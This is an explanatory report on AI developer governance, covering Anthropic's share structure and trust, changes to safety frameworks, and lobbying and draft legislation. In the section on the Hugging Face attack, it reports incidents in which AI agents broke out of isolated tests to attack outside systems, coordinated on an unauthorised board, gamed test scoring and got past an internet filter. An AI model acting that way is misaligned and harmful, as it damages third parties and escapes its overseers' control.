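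Over those three years, Anthropic strengthened an internal check while raising billions of dollars. Amazon and Google invested despite the check, so investors sometimes accept one, although OpenAI's history might suggest that they never do.

The trust can act only through the directors. It has no authority over strategy or daily management, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that it cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. If the trustees believed he was about to do something reckless, they would have to persuade their four directors to stop him. If that failed, they could replace the directors and ask the new ones to do it. The trustees would have to learn about the danger before doing any of this, and the process would take time.

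Anthropic's trustees would probably have to rely on the company's own staff, or outside experts, to tell them how dangerous a model is. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health organisation. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The trustees have experience of large institutions in trouble, which may be what they need to overrule a chief executive.

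### The founders' share

Anthropic plans to issue another special share, Class F, immediately before it completes its listing. The share will belong to Founder LLC, whose members are seven founders: Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president and board chair; Tom Brown; Jack Clark; Jared Kaplan; Sam McCandlish; and Chris Olah. It will carry 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. Ordinary shareholders will divide the other 49.9 per cent, however many shares they own. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra voting power.

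Founder LLC decides how to vote by a majority of its seven members, so any four can control the outcome, as Protos observes. Even if the other three founders and every public shareholder opposed them, the four would win by 50.1% to 49.9%. Benjamin Mann, whom people often call a co-founder, has no vote in Founder LLC.

The founders own much less of the company than they will control. Financial Express lists between 241 and 245 million shares for each founder, including some options and other rights, or about 1.7 billion between them. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 847 million shares are about 5 per cent of the company, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion. On these figures, the founders own about a tenth of Anthropic. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake, which would reduce the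 founders' combined stake to about 2 per cent without reducing their 50.1 per cent control.

A founder can lose membership of the LLC by resigning, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause". The Class F share disappears if membership stays below three for 90 days. Until then, the number of members needed to decide a vote falls as founders leave, from three when there are five members to two when there are three. If the members can't agree, the share's votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders, who would then decide the matter.

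Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, under agreements that the charities cannot revoke. These shares would matter mainly in a deadlock, and they probably make little difference, because even with them his total is only about 1 per cent higher than the average founder's.

### Who can overrule the trust?

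Changing a Delaware company's charter normally requires approval from its board and shareholders. If the change would harm the special rights of one class of shares, the holders of that class usually get a separate vote. The trust holds the only Class T share and elects most of the board, so under these rules alone nobody could take away the trust's powers without its consent.

Anthropic deliberately made it possible for sufficiently large supermajorities of shareholders to change its Long-Term Benefit Trust and the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. The company's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains this exception and describes the structure as an experiment, but does not say how large the supermajorities must be. Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of the arrangement, later obtained the charter from the State of Delaware. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, his account of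 it, confirms that the charter set a voting threshold for such changes. He thought Anthropic's public description was odd if it referred to this threshold, and he kept his earlier concerns. One of them was that a few large investors might together hold enough shares to reach a supermajority.

The new share structure appears to give different people the power to override the trust. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees vote through another new class of shares, Class E, which has no financial value and carries votes only on certain matters. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes these matters as specified protections. According to Mowshowitz, the employees' votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. An employee who joins a rival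 loses these votes, and the whole class expires when the founders' share does.

If Mowshowitz is right, the trust is a strong check on investors and a weaker one on the founders. Amazon and Google could no longer combine to remove it, and mostly hold shares without general votes anyway. But the trust is most likely to be needed when the founders want to do something the trustees think is dangerous. Anthropic's employees might side with the founders then, as over 90 per cent of OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive against the board in November 2023. They might also refuse, and four founders could not override the trust without their votes.

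The trust also lacks a public enforcer. OpenAI's foundation is a charity, so an attorney general can sue if its directors neglect its purpose. Under the agreement that created Anthropic's trust, the company can enforce the trust's terms, and so can groups of shareholders who have owned enough of Anthropic for long enough. If the trustees became too friendly with the founders, the people able to enforce those terms would mostly be the founders themselves and investors who might prefer friendly trustees.

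Anthropic has also planned for the trust losing its Class T share. KSL reports that if the new holder didn't support Anthropic's mission, the company's directors would still have to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose. The protection would be modest, since the new holder could choose most of the directors who interpret those provisions.

### Are shareholders a threat or a check?

The main argument for the founders' share is that public investors might force Anthropic to put profit first. If Anthropic delayed a dangerous model and its share price fell by a third, an investor could campaign to replace the directors or to have the company sold to a less careful owner. Anthropic told prospective investors that it might make decisions that conflict with their financial interests, and if it means this, it has a good reason to prevent investors from taking control.

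The trust already elects most of the board, so ordinary shareholders could not replace a majority of the directors even without the Class F share. The share's extra protection covers the other three seats, shareholders' proposals, and mergers and other changes that need a general vote. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports Anthropic's warning that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders.

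Investors can put pressure on a company without voting. Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, Rijo reports. The chip company Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of equipment rent in notes instead of cash. The notes carry 9 per cent interest, or 13 per cent if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a breach period. Anthropic has also promised to spend about $450 billion on cloud computing over seven to ten years and cannot cancel most of it, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Mowshowitz quotes. If Anthropic stopped training new models for a year, the founders could not use their votes to reduce these bills. The company had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, so it could probably survive a pause, though not an indefinite one.

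Shareholders also sometimes ask for more caution. Investors in Meta raised concerns about child safety at its annual meetings for years, and the company resisted. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about child safety. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes, so the investors could not outvote him.

Meta and SpaceX, whose stock-market listing in 2026 concentrated power in Musk's hands, are therefore useful comparisons for Anthropic. Anthropic differs from both because its founders have to persuade one another and an independent trust chooses most of its directors. Special voting shares are also common. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares.

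Anthropic may be unusually well governed compared with these companies, but that comparison doesn't show how control of the company has changed. Before the listing, its founders owned about a tenth of Anthropic and had no extra votes. Under the new structure, four of them can decide any general vote.

Going public brings some checks too. Anthropic had to publish its share structure and the agreements behind the trust and Founder LLC, which outsiders had previously known only in part. Listing will also let many more shareholders sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit with the public purpose. In an unlisted public benefit corporation, Delaware law requires them to hold at least 2 per cent of the shares, which would be worth $30 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL says Anthropic was expected to reach. Once the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough. Such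 lawsuits are still hard to win, because the law gives directors wide discretion over how to strike the balance.

Anthropic's founders could give up the Class F share whenever they like, but outsiders can only wait for them to leave. Once the founders give up the share or leave, the board will divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, which will slow down any shareholder trying to replace the directors. The trust would then become the strongest body in the company, because its own share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects this to happen well after Anthropic thinks AI will have transformed the world. If Anthropic is right about that timing, its founders will have the extra votes during the years when a mistake would matter most.

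## What happened to the limits developers set on themselves?

Whoever controls an AI developer can rewrite most of its safety promises, usually without asking anyone outside the company. Since 2024, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have all loosened limits they had set on themselves.

| Limit | Before | After | Main reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's usage policy, January 2024 | No "military and warfare" uses | No harming people or developing weapons | Clearer rules, and room for some national security work |
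| xAI's legal status, by May 2024 | Benefit corporation | Ordinary corporation | None in public |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | No exception for what rivals do | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | A rival's release may change the risks |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026 | No training or release of dangerous models without adequate safeguards | A duty to delay only in certain competitive situations | Pausing alone could leave the world less safe |

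### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models without such protections. Even then, Anthropic had reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival crossed the same threshold without equivalent ones.

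Version 3.0 turned the exception into something close to the rule. In the current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company separates what it plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and does not promise to do the latter alone. It commits itself to delay in two situations:

- It has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. This duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
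- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match their precautions before it continues.

If even one competitor is close behind and careless, neither duty applies. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing anyway. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

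Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons for the change besides its rivals. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the tests did not show that they were dangerous either. The federal government had become more interested in competitiveness than safety. And no single company could provide some of the safeguards that more dangerous models would need, including a security standard that the research organisation RAND considered impossible at present. To its credit, Anthropic changed the pledge openly rather than defining those safeguards so loosely that it could easily meet them.

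However, the original pledge to stop was meant for exactly the case where nobody can build a safeguard, so that is a strange reason to drop it. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode similarly criticizes version 3 for abandoning the commitment to slow down or stop when Anthropic can't give enough assurance about the risks.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, barred it from releasing a model whose risk remained high after safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) added a clause saying the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards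 more protective than the rival's.

These conditions make the clause much narrower than a right to copy the least careful competitor, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Fortune (2025) reports that Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, was among the clause's critics, and that OpenAI had also made testing for political disinformation voluntary. The Decoder noted that the new framework followed reports of much shorter safety reviews at the company.

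### Military work and xAI's public purpose

The other two changes did not depend on what rivals would do. OpenAI told The Intercept, which first reported the company's January 2024 change, that it wanted principles people could easily apply. OpenAI was already working with a Pentagon research agency on protecting open-source software, and the old ban made it unclear whether such work was allowed. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, replied that the old policy had plainly ruled out military work, whereas the new one stressed flexibility.

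An informed outsider could accept an exception for defensive security work, but in 2024 OpenAI removed its whole ban on military use. In June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The old wording would have been an obstacle to that contract, though perhaps not for long, since OpenAI could have deleted it in 2025 as easily as in 2024. Google also dropped its pledge on weapons in 2025.

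CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had ended its status as a public benefit corporation by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its founding purpose. The public learned about the change more than a year late. The change removed a fairly weak check, because only insiders and shareholders could have enforced the company's public purpose. xAI gave no reason for the decision, so nobody outside the company can judge whether it was defensible.

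### Would pausing alone make things worse?

The two framework changes rest at least partly on the argument that a careful developer achieves little by stopping if careless ones continue. Anthropic argues that if the careful developer stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research.

Invented numbers show what has to be true for this to work. Suppose a developer could continue at once, with a 4 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, or pause and reduce the chance to 1 per cent. If it pauses, a careless rival might take the lead, with a 6 per cent chance of causing one. Counting only the risk from whoever leads, and writing q for the probability that the rival takes over, the risk after a pause is

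1 × (1 − q) + 6 × q = 1 + 5q per cent.

Pausing is safer as long as q, the chance that a rival overtakes the developer, is below 0.6. If the rival is only as careless as the developer would have been, with a 4 per cent risk, the total risk from pausing is 1 + 3q per cent, which never exceeds 4. So a developer that relies on this argument has to believe that a rival would probably overtake it and that the rival is considerably more dangerous than it would have been.

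Whether the first belief holds depends on the length of the pause. The leading American developers are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, attributes these figures to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A six-week pause would use up less than a quarter of a six-month lead. An American competitor could overtake in that time, but it might not be much more dangerous than the developer that paused. The argument is therefore much stronger against an indefinite pause than against a short one.

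Rivals may also be more willing to slow down than the argument assumes. When it explained its new policy, Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". In September 2026, Amodei called for a voluntary slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (the former xAI) supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* However, companies can support such a call without slowing down.

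Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, which Anthropic counts as a success. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them, and that those companies then nearly always became more interested in the practices. If developers do copy one another's limits, they may also copy the exceptions to them.

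The exceptions also interact, so both companies can keep developing AI without breaking their commitments. OpenAI may loosen its requirements if a rival has weak safeguards, and Anthropic has no duty to delay unless its rivals are well behind or demonstrably safe.

Anthropic added a safeguard for decisions to go ahead in which a comparison with rivals plays a major role. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report behind such a decision, whereas normally the chief executive and one other officer decide. The board only has to consult the trust to change this rule, but the trust is due to elect most of the board, so it might be able to protect its own role.

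### Are these cases typical?

Selected examples can make a developer look as if it breaks its promises or keeps them. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes an exchange in which Calvin listed troubling acts by Anthropic, including version 3 of its policy and its heavy spending on speeding up AI research. Amodei answered with a list of costly acts of restraint, such as the delay of the Mythos model, the clash with the Pentagon and the refusal to sell to companies based in China. Both lists may be accurate, but each man chose which examples to include.

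In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a fixed set of questions to score sixteen companies on their public disclosures about eight commitments they had made to the White House from 2023 onward. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over half. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. A company that protected its weights well but disclosed nothing about it would also score zero, so the scores measure public evidence more than conduct.

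At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. Twenty companies eventually signed the pledge. The research organisation METR counted twelve published policies by March 2025. xAI's was a draft, and the company missed its own deadline for the final version by about three months.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* grades developers on safety more broadly. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while the other five companies got a D or worse. No company scored above a D for preparing to control AI more capable than people. The institute campaigns against the race to build such systems, but it gave Anthropic its highest mark. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had improved slightly since July 2025, which is evidence against a steady decline.

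To see whether limits have become weaker over time, Anthropic's record of its own changes is more useful than these counts. It lists eight revisions between October 2024 and July 2026. Two, versions 3.1 and 3.3, mostly clarified or refined existing terms. The main changes in the others were:

| Version | Looser | Tighter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full testing every six months instead of three; a model able to copy itself and survive unaided no longer triggers stricter safeguards automatically | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; new reports on capabilities and safeguards |
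| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define tests for the next level in advance | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | None |
| 3.0, February 2026 | The duty to pause depends on rivals | Regular risk reports, public safety goals, some outside review |
| 3.2, April 2026 | None | The trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
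| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrower threshold for AI research; fully unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff | Anthropic must disclose that it has redacted a public report |

Five of these six versions loosened at least one term, and five tightened at least one. But counting this way gives the pledge to pause the same weight as a rule about redactions. In 2026, the tightened terms mostly covered what Anthropic must report and who may review it, while the loosened terms included whether it must pause. Better reporting can help outsiders object, but it doesn't let them enforce their objections.

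Version 2.2 took effect in the same month that Anthropic first put the security standard into practice. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that criminals were more likely to get past its safeguards than to take the files. That argument is reasonable, and people often discover that a standard is badly drafted when they have to meet it, though that is also when they have the strongest motive to find fault with it.

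Anthropic has kept some promises early. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal system that could find ways around its biological weapons safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it paid to look for them. By its own assessment, it met the goal on 6 October, almost three months ahead of schedule, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* reports that in November the company added controls on customers who let Claude take physical actions autonomously, but such controls don't restrict Anthropic's own research.

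### The Hugging Face attack

Developers have also stopped work that no promise clearly required them to stop. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) could break into computers. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored.

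OpenAI responded by pausing one kind of training for two weeks and keeping its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework and introduced monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. On 20 September an agent in training got past an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused all other tool-use training and testing of its most capable models. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

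Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company halted its external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These pauses lost developers money and time, so they count against the view that developers only accept limits when they lose nothing by doing so. But the pauses also came under unusual pressure. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible, and carrying on as before would have been hard to defend to customers or the government.

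The safety committee of OpenAI's foundation could have ordered the company to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, but Reuters described the decision as OpenAI's own. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have gone to court, but that would have taken months. Federal officials could restrict sales, as they did with Anthropic's models in June. None of them had a ready-made power to halt training inside a company.

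OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers the training pause, the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra and the internal bodies that oversee such decisions. OpenAI had apparently launched a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to a report linked in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Techkoll is a Swedish site where an editor checks articles written by AI. If the report is right, about seven weeks passed between the news that GPT-6.1 Astra had been shelved and the release of its successor. That may have been long enough to fix the fault, but to confirm it, outsiders would need to see how the new model did on the tests its predecessor failed.

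### Anthropic reaches its own threshold

One of Anthropic's limits had its first serious test in November. Under version 3.4, a model counts as "highly capable" if Anthropic sees or expects AI progress at double its earlier rate (two years of progress in one), plausibly because AI is doing much of the research.

METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research with access to confidential data. Its best estimate was that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and said it looked as if Anthropic had crossed it,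 according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told them it had met it. The company based this on the models it expected to build, and said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not met the threshold by itself.

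Under version 2.2, a model that could accelerate research this dramatically required at least enough security to keep out state-backed thieves. Anthropic had pledged not to continue without it. The company might have replied that no existing model had crossed the threshold, but it would have had to settle that question before training the next one. Under version 3.4, once a model crosses the threshold, heavily redacted risk reports must get outside review and the two conditional duties to delay apply, but Anthropic could otherwise continue.

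Anthropic still postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, eleven days after the company's shares were due to start trading. Mathur reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, that it had fixed over 18,000 security problems, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Investors did not seem to mind. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* relays a *Financial Times* report that the shares were up 8 per cent, though share prices move for many reasons.

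Accounts differ on what Anthropic paused. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a halt to the general release of new advanced models, whereas Mathur describes a delay in training. METR found that Anthropic was already using several unreleased models for its own research, so a halt to releases alone might increase its lead.

For at least a few weeks, the delay has about the same effect the original pledge might have had, and it weakens the claim that a developer would lose too much by slowing down alone. But the pledge would have required Anthropic to wait until its safeguards were adequate, while the company can end this delay when it chooses. Amodei still considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable. HuffPost Greece reports that Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Amodei has also asked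 for a law that would let regulators block training and releases they consider too dangerous, so the final decision would no longer be his.

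## How do developers shape the laws that would check them?

Amodei is asking for a law under which he would no longer make the final decision. Six weeks before he published that request, journalists obtained a draft of such a law that Anthropic had written. Critics of the draft thought it would make dangerous models harder to stop.

Developers have good reason to help write laws about AI, because they know much more than legislators about how their models work and which tests are practical. But a law is one of the few external checks that can force a developer to stop, so any developer that helps write one is influencing a check on itself.

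### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry influences the rules or officials meant to control it so that they serve its interests instead of the public's. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is especially likely where technology changes quickly, companies know more than their regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Legislators who realise they don't understand such an industry ask for advice, and the people best able to advise them usually work in that industry.

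*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that regulatory capture can happen without corruption. Groups other than AI developers could also gain from capture. Lawyers, teachers and health care companies may all want a regulator to protect them from AI, so a captured regulator could be too strict as well as too lenient.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about the industry's influence. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems politicians work on, and thirteen mentioned direct advocacy such as lobbying. The experts also mentioned the industry's influence on academic research (ten), its control over the information policymakers receive (nine), its prestige (seven) and its influence on the media (seven). Most of their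 concerns were about regulatory capture leading to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals. The counts reflect which channels these experts had noticed and don't measure how well any of them works.

One example of the information channel is an estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI.

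Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies can also use their own safety work to resist outside oversight. Companies can sue as well. xAI and the US Justice Department challenged Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and the state replaced it in May 2026 before any court had ruled, though the lawsuits may not have been the main reason. The privacy group EPIC thought the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

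### Lobbying and election money

Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). In California it spent at least $90,000 within a year promoting policies that favour building data centres.

Much more money has gone into elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that supports lighter regulation, planned to spend $125 million on the 2026 congressional races. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, which backs candidates who favour safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Meta put $65 million into politics but later withdrew $25 million,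 according to a journalist whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

The AI industry has more money than its opponents, but it has not been winning. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and in 2026 CCIA failed to stop a broad AI law in Connecticut. In November 2026 the Democrats, who have mostly resisted attempts to weaken state AI laws, won majorities in both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. The industry might have done even worse without its spending, but these results make it hard to believe that developers can simply buy the laws they want.

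Developers may have more influence over the details of a law than over whether to regulate AI at all. Millions of people can have an opinion about regulation, but very few will read a bill's definition of "imminent".

### The White House Accord

The federal government has so far relied mainly on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

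Amodei welcomed the accord. But *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), an article on the Greek site InfoCom, reports that he argued one company breaking its voluntary commitments would be enough to put the public at risk. The accord might still do some good if the auditors find problems and the companies fix them, but it would do harm if Congress took it as a reason not to pass a law.

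### What the states already require

States have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements but allows 72 hours for reports. Illinois passed a related law, SB 315, in 2026.

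State courts can also order a company to stop harmful conduct, even without an AI-specific law. Mowshowitz reports that eight states suing OpenAI have asked for a ban on further testing of its advanced models until it has adequate safeguards.

A federal law could override all of this through preemption, the power of federal law to displace state law. There are respectable arguments for doing so. Arnold and Amdur (2026) argue in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid* that Congress should act rather than the states, because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argues that inconsistent state rules are particularly expensive for small businesses. The main argument against preemption is that Congress is slow. When an early version of one federal bill would have overridden state laws for three years, Doug Fiefia, a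 Republican state legislator from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (quoted in Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

Anthropic has often supported state AI laws. In May 2025 it lobbied against the proposed ban on them, which angered White House officials, according to *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025). It endorsed SB 53, arguing that without such a law, competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. It also backed a Massachusetts safety bill that OpenAI objected to, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (June 2026) reported that the company had asked Congress to leave state laws alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic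 risks.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing a draft federal bill to congressional offices. The draft would require developers to publish safety frameworks, report on each new model, protect whistleblowers, undergo outside evaluation, and report serious incidents to the Department of Commerce.

The government could also halt a model's release, internal use or further development. Accounts of the draft by CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, by the journalist Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, and by Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, describe the procedure:

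1. An evaluator that finds an imminent risk tells Commerce within 72 hours.
2. The Commerce Secretary signs a detailed case that the model poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm has to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
3. Commerce takes the case to one court, the federal district court in Washington, and has to prove that nothing less restrictive would work.
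4. The judge decides every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluator, and has to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.
5. Any order expires after 45 days. To renew it, Commerce has to prove the whole case again.

No other federal department could suspend a model under the draft, although Anthropic says the government would keep its export controls and national security powers.

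The obvious comparison is the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored in the House of Representatives in July. For that version of the act, the table relies on the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and one of the act's two lead authors.

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act, July version | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
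| Harm that counts | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from three causes | Nearly the same figures, but more causes, including chemical and nuclear weapons | California defines catastrophic risk with the same figures |
| Who can halt a model | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | The Commerce Secretary; the developer can then challenge the order | State courts, under their general powers |
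| How long a halt lasts | 45 days | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one | The court decides |
| Outside evaluators | Register with Commerce but need no licence | Need a licence from Commerce | California requires developers to disclose how far they used them |
| Incident reports | To Commerce | To Commerce, and to states that ask for them | To the state |
| New safety standards | Congress would have to pass another law | Commerce must set minimum requirements within 180 days | State legislatures can add them |
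| Effect on state laws | Overrides rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports, and lists states' power to halt models | Overrides new duties on the same three subjects | Not applicable |

The FRONTIER Act shares some of the features that critics disliked in Anthropic's draft. Both bills set a high threshold for harm, let only the Commerce Department act for the federal government against an imminent catastrophe, and override state rules on the same three subjects. Anthropic's draft is better in some ways. Hashim praises its provisions on security, on models that break containment and on automated AI research. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, prefers its rules on evaluators' access to information.

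The draft is weaker mainly where someone outside the company would have to make a decision. The Commerce Department could not halt a model on its own, refuse to license an incompetent evaluator, or raise the safety standard as models improved.

### The critics' objections

The attack on Hugging Face would not have met the threshold for a halt, because it killed nobody and did less than $1 billion in damage. Mowshowitz thinks such thresholds looked like a reasonable compromise before the summer's incidents but no longer do.

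The word "imminent" could matter even more than the figures. The draft requires the risk to be "present or impending", and Wiblin asks whether a credible 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction next year would count. That is about 800 million expected deaths, yet a judge might refuse to halt a model that posed this risk while allowing an order against one that was about to kill 51 people. The FRONTIER Act uses the same phrase, so it may have the same problem.

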